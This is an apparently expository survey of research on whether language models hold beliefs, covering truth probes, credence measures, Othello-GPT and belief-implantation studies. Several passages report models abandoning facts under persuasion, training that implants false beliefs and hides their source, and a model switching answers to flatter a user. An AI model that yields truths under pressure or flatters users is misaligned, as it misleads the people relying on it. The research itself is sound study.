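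The enzyme answers are hard to reconcile with any simple view of whose beliefs they express. If the beliefs are the network's, it contradicts itself whenever its instructions change. They could instead belong to the characters, in which case Qwen3 is wrong, Claude is right and neither needs to be inconsistent. But when the researchers asked the model as Qwen3 which AI gets these enzymes wrong, it named the Qwen models. Together, its answers as Qwen3 amount to "The enzymes don't need lipoic acid, and I am wrong about that", which is very close to Moore's paradox. A network that knows some chemistry and is playing someone who doesn't would produce answers like these. So might a network that has learned one fact about enzymes and another about Qwen3 without connecting them.

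### Talking a model out of the round Earth

If the believer is a conversation, its firmest beliefs should last until the conversation ends. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tests this with five claims that people rarely give up: that two plus two is four, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The study compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026. In each conversation, the user pressured the model in 20 ways. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model can't really know anything because it learned only from text, and then used its concessions against it.

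Every model eventually abandoned the claim it was defending. DeepSeek's reasoning model said that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. The newer models often resisted appeals to friendship, but not arguments about whether they could know anything. For example, they would agree that their confidence was only a matter of statistics, then withdraw the claim a few messages later. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated even arithmetic as a position to defend with arguments, and abandoned it when they had no arguments left. A person who can't answer a sceptic usually still believes that two plus two is four.

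The standard for giving way was low. The researchers ran each conversation five times, so a model gave 100 answers about each claim, and they counted it as giving way at a given point if it did so in even one of the five runs. Refusing to take a side also counted as giving way. They didn't report how often models gave way, and models sometimes returned to the truth later in the conversation. They also didn't try the script on people, some of whom would probably say something false to end a twenty-round argument.

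An interpretationist cares less about a model writing "The Earth is flat" than about what it does next. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world lit by a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that the change had spread to what it wrote afterwards, but someone playing a part would add the same kind of detail. A better check would be to ask, in the same conversation, how long it takes to fly from Sydney to Santiago. The direct flight takes about twelve hours, which would be impossible on the usual flat-earth map, where the two cities are on opposite sides of the world. If the model still answered "about twelve hours", it would have changed what it said about the Earth's shape but not what it relied on to answer other questions.

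## What would show that a model's internal states track what it says?

If a chatbot agreed that the Earth is flat but still gave the right flight time from Sydney to Santiago, something inside it would probably still represent the Earth as round. Engineers can look for that representation directly by recording every activation, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. They can also change any of these numbers and run the same text again. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access makes up for weaknesses in the behavioural evidence. For example, an experimenter can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens, but it is unclear whether a model would care about the dollar.

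The recorded activations are only a long list of numbers, though. Before they start looking, researchers need to decide what would make some of these numbers a belief about boiling water, because with so many numbers they are likely to find some pattern that fits.

### Information, use and error

Grammar is a simpler case to start with. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are", so it may have an internal state that represents whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for such a state. Under the information condition, the state must reliably carry information about the subject's number. Under the use condition, the model must rely on that information to produce its output.

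Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns both conditions into experiments. To test for information, researchers run the model on many sentences, record its activations and train a probe on some of the recordings. The probe, a simple classifier, sees only the activations and never the sentence. If it can tell singular from plural subjects in sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information. Harding measures how much they carry with a formula from information theory:

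I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the feature and h is the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit. If the probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. They may carry more, because a better probe might have a lower average error.

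A model's activations can carry information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, Harding proposes removing the information from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the model does worse. This is difficult for two reasons. First, nobody knows how the later parts of the network extract the information, so hiding it from one probe may leave it available in another form. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly extract it as the network does. Second, the same activations carry other information. In "The man with the children waves at us", an imprecise change might also erase the information about which noun is the subject, and the model would then do worse whether or not it used the information being tested.

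Harding's third criterion is that the state must be able to be wrong. For example, an edge-detecting neuron is wrong when it fires and there is no edge. If a state represented whatever triggered it, it could never be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), note a similar problem with Fred Dretske's definition of information, under which a state can carry the information that an edge is present only if there is an edge.

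Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Chalmers treats it as a test that a theory of content must pass, and not as part of what gives a state its content. Whichever view is right, anyone who wants to explain a model's mistakes by its beliefs needs a way to tell when a belief is at fault. Millière and Buckner describe a procedure for this:

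1. Find an error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject ("The key to the cabinets are").
2. Check how the probe classifies the activations. If it classifies them as singular, the error probably arose somewhere else.
3. If it classifies them as plural, shift them to values that it classifies as singular, and leave everything else unchanged.
4. See whether the model now writes "is".

If it does, the original error was probably a misrepresentation. The procedure assumes researchers already have a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, for example one based on what training selected it to do.

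The same steps could show why a model says that a pinch of salt makes water boil sooner. If a probe for truth classifies the claim as true, and shifting the activations towards "false" makes the model correct itself, then the model probably had a false belief about salt. If the probe already classifies the claim as false, the model may just be repeating what cooks write.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

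A state that represents grammatical number tracks only one feature of a sentence, but beliefs can be about anything. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

| Standard | One way to pass | One way to fail |
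|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the state is usually right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Spain" as false | It does no better than chance on simple facts |
| Coherence: its verdicts fit together and survive rewording | It gives the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" | It marks a sentence and its negation as true |
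| Uniformity: the same method of reading it works in every subject | A probe trained on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants | Researchers need a different probe for plants |
| Use: the model relies on it as a believer would | When researchers change "Umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain | The model still recommends the umbrella |

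No single standard, whether accuracy, coherence or use, is enough. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which share other features, such as being easy to verify online. A probe could detect one of those features instead of truth. Coherence is easier to check because researchers don't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to 100 per cent. But coherence doesn't show that claims are true, since the claims in a consistent novel are coherent too. Use is hard to test because what a believer does also depends on what she wants. For example, an honest adviser and a liar can both rely on the same true belief and say different things.

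Herrmann and Levinstein chose the standards partly because they are useful to researchers, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that stored its beliefs about cities and plants in different ways would be harder to interpret, but it could still have both sets of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. An interpretationist could therefore credit a model with beliefs even if no state inside it met the four standards. Failure to meet them would count much more heavily against the model having beliefs for a representationalist, who requires such a state.

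### A test for the mountain sentence

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. They could train a probe on sentences about other subjects, half of them true and half false, with "not" appearing equally often in both halves. They could then test it on the mountain sentence, its negation, a paraphrase, a French translation and a consequence for cooking. If the probe detects the model's belief, it should classify the negation as false and the other four sentences as true.

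The researchers then give the model a note containing the mountain sentence and, as it reads the note, shift its state from "true" towards "false". They ask whether it agrees with each of the five sentences. If the model relies on that state, all five answers should change together, so that it accepts the negation and rejects the other four, including the claim that beans take longer to cook. Its answer about the capital of Spain should stay the same. A shift of the same size in a random direction should have little effect. If it changed the answers too, the original changes might only show that the researchers had damaged the network.

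A less careful team might train its probe only on sentences without "not" and find that it classifies 95 per cent of new sentences of that kind correctly. The next table uses invented numbers to show how such a probe could still fail.

| Sentence | Probe's estimate that the model holds it true | Model agrees, before the shift | Model agrees, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain | 97% | 98% | 34% |
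| Water does not boil at a lower temperature on a mountain | 90% | 3% | 5% |
| The higher you climb, the cooler water is when it boils | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| L'eau bout à une température plus basse en montagne | 55% | 97% | 96% |
| Beans take longer to cook on a mountain | 88% | 96% | 95% |
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The probe gives the negation 90 per cent, although the model itself nearly always rejects it. The probe has therefore found something other than belief, perhaps whether a sentence combines familiar words. It is also close to guessing on the French sentence. It would seem to work if we looked only at the first row, or only at the English sentences without "not".

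The shift changes the model's answer only for the exact wording in the note. This could mean that the state concerns a string of words and not a fact about water, or that the model answered the other questions from memory, as a hiker might if someone muddled her thoughts while she was reading. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent from dispositional attitudes. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment and would show up in a network's activations, while a dispositional one is stored in the weights until something activates it. The researchers changed an activation but not the weights, so the model could still have drawn on a dispositional attitude to answer the other questions.

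Researchers could rule out memory by inventing a liquid and telling the model in a note that the liquid boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The model would have to get its answers about the liquid from the note. If the shift still affected only the original wording, it would be hard to argue that the state was a belief.

### From the probability of a word to confidence in a claim

A model produces probabilities whenever it writes, but the probability it gives to "yes" may not be its credence, or how firmly it holds a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three ways of measuring credence and find problems with all of them.

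The first is to ask the model how confident it is. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model might reply "95 per cent" once and "80 per cent" the next time. The second is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the counts depend on settings that users control. One of these is temperature, T, which affects how the network turns its raw score x for each word into a probability p:

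pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

If "yes" scores 2 points more than "no" and these are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 88 per cent at a temperature of 1, 98 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 2, though the model's opinion presumably hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, and not excluding unlikely words. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why an answer's frequency should equal the model's confidence in it.

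The third way is to take the probabilities of the words directly. But a credence applies to a proposition rather than a word, so some rule has to connect word probabilities to credences. Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40 per cent. Other affirmative answers get 14 per cent, negative answers 6, hedges such as "probably" 30 and irrelevant words 10.

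| Rule | Credence | Keeling and Street's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use the probability of "yes" | 40% | "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes |
| Add up all the affirmative answers | 40 + 14 = 54% | Irrelevant words such as "triangle" take some of the probability |
| Divide the affirmative answers by the affirmative and negative answers together | 54 / (54 + 6) = 90% | "Probably" and "perhaps" also express an attitude to the claim |

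Rewording the question can also change the probabilities. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, but a model may give "yes" a different probability in each case.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the third rule, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They weren't answering Keeling and Street, but their case for it can serve as a reply. They define the model's credence in a proposition p as

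cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of answers that assent when someone asks "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total probability of answers that dissent. They leave out answers that comment on the model's own certainty. In their view, "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a remark about the speaker, and a good speaker's remarks should match her credence. Nobody could check whether a model's do if the remarks had already gone into measuring its credence.

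Hofweber and colleagues' rule for measuring a model's credence counts only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it gives a strange result when a model mostly hedges. If "yes" had a probability of 2 per cent, "probably" had 98 per cent and "no" had zero, the model would count as completely certain. The rule also uses one fixed wording of the question, without explaining why that wording is better than others. Hofweber and colleagues intend the rule only for what they call revealed belief and say that it won't work for a model that can lie. It is also harder to apply to an assistant that reasons in writing first, because the probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning. But the rule doesn't require a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 100 per cent, so researchers can use it to look for incoherence.

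Keeling and Street's objections show that no simple formula is guaranteed to give a model's credence. There can still be reason to trust a measure if it predicts what the model does, as stated probabilities did for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. Averaging several answers would also reduce the effect of chance.

### From one belief to a whole mind

Chalmers's proposed thought log would record everything a model believes and wants. He calls this programme propositional interpretability, because it explains AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. It has a precedent in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), in which David Lewis imagines knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. Engineers can come close to knowing that much about a model, though nobody ever will about a person, but they have no complete theory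 of which computations amount to which attitudes.

Each existing method provides part of what a log would need. A probe tests for one proposition that researchers choose in advance, so they would miss a belief they hadn't thought of. Sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, can find things nobody was looking for. But these are mostly concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a concept alone can't be true or false. A model's written reasoning is in whole sentences, but it may leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer.

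It is also hard to tell which attitude a state belongs to. A state that represents the beans as cooked could be a belief, a goal or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Hofweber and colleagues add imagination. Someone who imagines being a head chef hasn't made a mistake just because they aren't one. A probe that reliably separates true sentences from false ones might not be detecting beliefs. Keeling and Street point out that it would also work if the model had desires about propositions and these happened to be stronger for the true ones.

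Chalmers thinks researchers can begin without settling whether models have minds. He uses a broader category, generalized propositional attitudes, that doesn't require a mind. It includes even the states of a thermostat, which in some sense represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. But a log of these attitudes might predict what a model will say about boiling water without showing that the model believes any of it in the way a hiker does.

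### Why a probe isn't enough without behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Following Michael Bratman, they use "acceptance" to mean treating something as a basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A mountain guide might doubt a storm forecast but plan as if it were certain, because being caught in a storm could kill the whole party. Her plans would be coherent, and she would rely on the forecast throughout. If a model did the same, an internal state that marked the storm as certain could pass many of the same tests as a belief.

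Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by comparing different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs, which a thinker has in some contexts but not others. A model might use a fact about boiling points when answering physics questions but ignore it when writing recipes, and testing a probe only on physics questions would not reveal this.

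Friedman and Duede compare this to a point John Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight, and biologists understand what feathers do because they have watched birds fly. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with what models do, varying their training, their standing instructions, the wording of prompts, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation is included in the input.

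Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing against reading beliefs off a single probe, but it is weaker against internal evidence in general, because researchers can use the same probe in many situations. For example, they could ask a model about boiling points in a quiz and then in a recipe for kidney beans, which can make people ill if undercooked. If the state appeared only when a mistake would be dangerous, it would look more like acceptance. If it stayed the same in both settings but weakened when the user reported reliable thermometer readings that contradicted it, it would look more like belief. Friedman and Duede mostly criticise existing techniques, and they allow that a probe might distinguish belief from acceptance with the right dataset, though they regard designing one as a research task in itself. The intervention in the use condition already depends on behaviour, since researchers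 can judge whether it worked only by what the model writes next.

### What internal evidence can establish about content

Suppose all these tests succeed, and one state explains what a model says in English and French about boiling, how it plans meals and how it responds to thermometer readings. What this shows about the content of the model's belief depends on whether that content is wide or narrow.

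If content is wide, the tests can show that the model has a state that functions as a belief, but not that the belief is about H₂O. The Earth and Twin Earth models would pass the same tests, so researchers would also need to know where the training text came from. Harding avoids the problem by defining representation relative to a task the researcher chooses, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general theory shouldn't depend on that choice.

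Internal evidence still matters if a state's content depends partly on its surroundings, because surroundings can only give content to a state that exists. If a model's answers about mountains, French kettles and beans came from unrelated stores of phrases, a representationalist would have good reason to deny that it had the belief, regardless of what "water" meant to the people who wrote its training text.

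If content is narrow, it depends only on what is inside the model, so complete internal evidence and the right theory would together settle what the model believes. Researchers could check whether the model's state for "boils" has the right conceptual role, and so whether premise 2 is true on its demanding reading. They would still have to decide which inferences count towards that role, and philosophers haven't agreed on that even for people.

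## What have tests of models' internal states found?

A probe that detects what a model believes about boiling water should classify the sentence "Water does not boil at a lower temperature on a mountain" as false. The first truth probes did badly on negated sentences like this one. Newer probes do much better, but it is still unclear how much models rely on the states these probes detect. The clearest case of a network relying on such a state involves a board game.

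### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and ran them through OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activations for five subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes classified the statements fairly well, which suggested that they were detecting a general sign of truth.

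In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and also tested the probes on negated statements. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes they tested on negations did worse than guessing. Including some negated statements in the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 63 per cent. A probe that ignored "not" would get every negation wrong, while one that called every negated sentence false would get about half of them right. The probes had probably learned a mixture of features that correlate with truth in simple sentences, such as being commonly believed.

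Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave it pairs of sentences, one plain and one negated, and trained it to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the plain sentence, and p⁻ the probability it gives to the negated one. The first term penalises the probe if the two don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. But a probe can also get a perfect score of zero by giving 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one, whether or not the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probes converged on that solution anyway, and their accuracy was barely above chance. Neither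 experiment tested whether the model used the information the probe detected.

### Newer probes and the word "not"

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and test results depend on which layer researchers examine. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using simple statements about which country a city is in. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. On negated statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they almost always ranked the false statement above the true one. In the middle layers, probes trained only on plain statements also ranked negated ones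 correctly.

This fits an earlier finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, summarised in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). They found one pattern in the activations that tracks truth and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the second pattern dominates in early layers and fades later. That doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes failed in late layers, the last nine of LLaMA's 60. Differences in the models and statements tested may account for the rest.

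Probes could also succeed by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for a well-known study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported that true and false statements separate along a single direction in a model's activations. One of their probes, trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, was right 97 per cent of the time on statements about what Spanish words mean. A classifier given only the wording was right 49 per cent of the time. The two sets of statements seem to have little in common apart from truth. But when the training statements all said "larger" and the test statements all said "smaller", the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7 per cent of the time. It may have learned to check whether the first number was big.

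The newer probes therefore meet the accuracy standard on simple facts, and those for middle layers also pass the negation test for coherence. They do less well on uniformity across subjects. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, close to guessing, but one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present in a form the first probe couldn't detect. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones.

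*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) used methods for editing stored facts to measure how far models share knowledge between languages. Models that answered consistently in two languages did not always use the same representation of the fact for both, especially when the languages had different scripts. A model could therefore answer a question about boiling water correctly in English and Hindi using a separate representation of the fact for each language.

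### Does the model use a general sense of truth?

Marks and Tegmark also shifted a model's activations along the truth direction while it was labelling statements as true or false. The model then tended to label false statements true and true ones false. This is evidence that the model uses this internal state, but only for one narrow task. A believer would also rely on it when answering questions and making plans.

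Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a more general state in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model gave a wrong answer to please a user. A probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, so the activations contain a direction that separates truth from falsehood across a very broad range of cases.

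Ying and colleagues tested whether this direction affects what a model says by steering a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it judged answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. The general direction is the better candidate for a state that marks whatever the model believes, but these experiments gave no evidence that the model uses it to get facts right. Ying and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that the general direction is a blend of specific directions and only the specific ones affect the output.

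### Flipping a square in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing where each player's discs are.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games of Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as "C4", and the network was never given the board or the rules. After training, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games, since a version trained without any games that began with one particular opening move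 out of the four possible still made almost no errors in games it had never been given.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent for a similar probe on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes did badly at first, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that they were right more than 99 per cent of the time if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The network had represented the board relative to the player about to move.

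To find out whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and recorded which moves it predicted.
2. They changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white.
3. They worked out which moves would be legal on the altered board.
4. They checked whether the network now predicted those moves.

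After the edit, the network's predictions nearly always matched the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, they differed by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

Othello-GPT meets the use condition more clearly than any of the truth probes. It also shows how such a state can be wrong. After the edit, the network's internal board has a black disc where the game has a white one, and the network makes moves that would be legal if the disc were black.

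Later work showed that the network applies the rules of Othello in a piecemeal way. Researchers led by Jennifer Lin found in 2024 that many of its neurons, the simple units that make up the network, follow narrow rules about particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules automatically. In one layer, short rules described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. For example, a neuron might respond only when a certain square is a legal move because of discs along one diagonal. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a pattern like this, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases. It fell that far in only 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern made the same square legal. (These figures leave out the squares near the centre, where the effect was weaker.)

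The network can represent the board without having a single representation of the rule about trapping discs. It uses local rules that depend on the state of the board, which earlier layers compute. A critic could say that the network has only a large collection of special cases and doesn't understand the rule. But people who speak a language fluently may also follow its grammar without having one general rule in mind.

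A version trained on about 112,000 championship games gives more reason for doubt. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which two different openings led to the same board. The championship version predicted a particular next move after one opening and rejected it after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a few of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version trained on 20 million random games didn't have these problems. A probe can therefore read the board accurately from a network that treats the same board inconsistently, which is a failure of coherence.

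Othello-GPT has only about 25 million parameters and has never processed a sentence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they also learned the layout of the board. The result therefore doesn't depend on one network design, but it still concerns a game in which the moves completely determine the board. What people write about water is a less reliable guide to how water behaves, because writers leave things out and make mistakes.

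### Beakers, cities and dates

The closest equivalent in language is a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained two language models on short texts about pouring liquids between beakers. They combined activations from a text in which the first beaker was emptied with activations from a text in which the second was emptied. Neither text said that both were empty, but the models' continuations from the combined activations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than continuations from either text alone. The effect was much less reliable than in Othello, but it suggests that the models kept track of the beakers' contents and that this information affected what they wrote next.

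Studies of what models represent about the wider world have mostly tested whether the information is present in their activations, rather than whether the models use it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes on the activations to predict their latitudes and longitudes. The probes worked well for places around the world, but much less well within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had lived. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) did the same with statistics about regions and companies, using models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on a few dozen examples was often more accurate than the figure the model wrote, particularly for less common statistics.

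These readouts do not show that a model has a belief about each figure. A probe could estimate a town's unemployment rate from activations that mainly reflect how rich the town is. The model would then contain useful information about unemployment, but the probe would compute the rate.

### Training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F

Researchers can also try to give a model a new belief and see what changes, rather than looking for beliefs it already has. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with false claims on Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on them along with ordinary web text. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers compared training on these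 documents with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

They then tested how deeply the models held each claim. They gave the models tasks where the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models continued to treat most of the claims implanted with documents as true in all these tests, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Claims stated in the prompt influenced the models' work almost as widely, but the models often dropped them when challenged.

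Claims that contradicted basic knowledge did worst. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find mistakes in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. This looks like the kind of fragmented belief that Friedman and Duede describe.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal states with an ordinary truth probe. The probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for most claims that had only been stated in the prompt, even though the model abandoned those easily. The probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim the model is temporarily going along with, which is another weakness they warned about.

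A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20 false claims and 20 true ones. The researchers looked for any single direction in the model's internal states that separated the false claims from the true ones. They found one for most claims, but not for those about events after the model's original training or for three of the five about slightly earlier events. Even where such a direction exists, the model may still believe the claim, because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text and the direction may reflect that difference.

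Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim stated before each one, and tested it on claims it had never seen. They counted a response as a success only when the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

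Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's activations into the words those activations made more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When the original model processed a false claim, its activations produced many such words. In the trained model, false claims produced about as few as true statements did. However, the trained model gave up these claims under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single claim. By "believes", Sutradhar and Roger mean only that the model behaves as if it does. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this makes its behaviour less trustworthy as evidence, because they had trained it to pass that test.

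Training a model on documents about one false claim can change more than one of its beliefs. Models trained this way also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, whereas the model trained to accept claims from its prompt mostly kept this ability.

In both studies, the implanted claims affected the models' behaviour, and their internal states changed too. Unlike Li and colleagues' work on Othello-GPT, neither study altered those internal states directly to test whether they caused the behaviour.

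### Do models know more than they say?

Sometimes a probe gives the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on about 1,700 questions, such as who married a certain person or wrote a certain book. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared two rankings of the answers, one based only on the model's output probabilities and one produced by a probe that used its activations.

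One study defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one ranks higher. For example, two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so the score is 83 per cent if five are in the right order. Across three models, a probe of the models' internal states gave scores that were on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than those from the best measure based on their outputs. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

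Several studies from late 2026 found much smaller advantages.

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) started from everything it could learn from a model's outputs and then added its activations. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the score for detecting errors by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points at most, compared with predictions based on features of the question. It points out that correctness depends on the world, so a model need not represent it. By contrast, a model's activations must somehow encode whether it is about to refuse a question or make up an answer.
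- Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, first argued that activations contain more information about correctness than models use. They later retitled the paper "Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not".

The newer results don't simply overturn the older one. A probe can predict errors well by detecting which questions are hard, so the newer studies were right to control for difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so difficulty couldn't have helped their probe. But they trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, and some of its success may have come from that training.

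Even if the hidden knowledge is real, it probably doesn't amount to belief. People can often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and we would usually say they knew it, but they can act on the name once they see it. A model that ranks an answer first internally but never gives it fails the use condition, at least for that question. An interpretationist would have little reason to say the model has the belief, since nothing it does depends on the answer.

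Flattery is a more worrying kind of divergence because it affects the presumption of sincerity in premise 3. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They collected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on other kinds of truth detected these cases better in the base version of Llama 70B (scoring 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). A probe whose training also included examples of flattery detected it well even in the chat version. The chat model's internal state therefore differs when it gives in to a user, although the probe may be detecting the act of giving in rather than a judgement that the answer is false.

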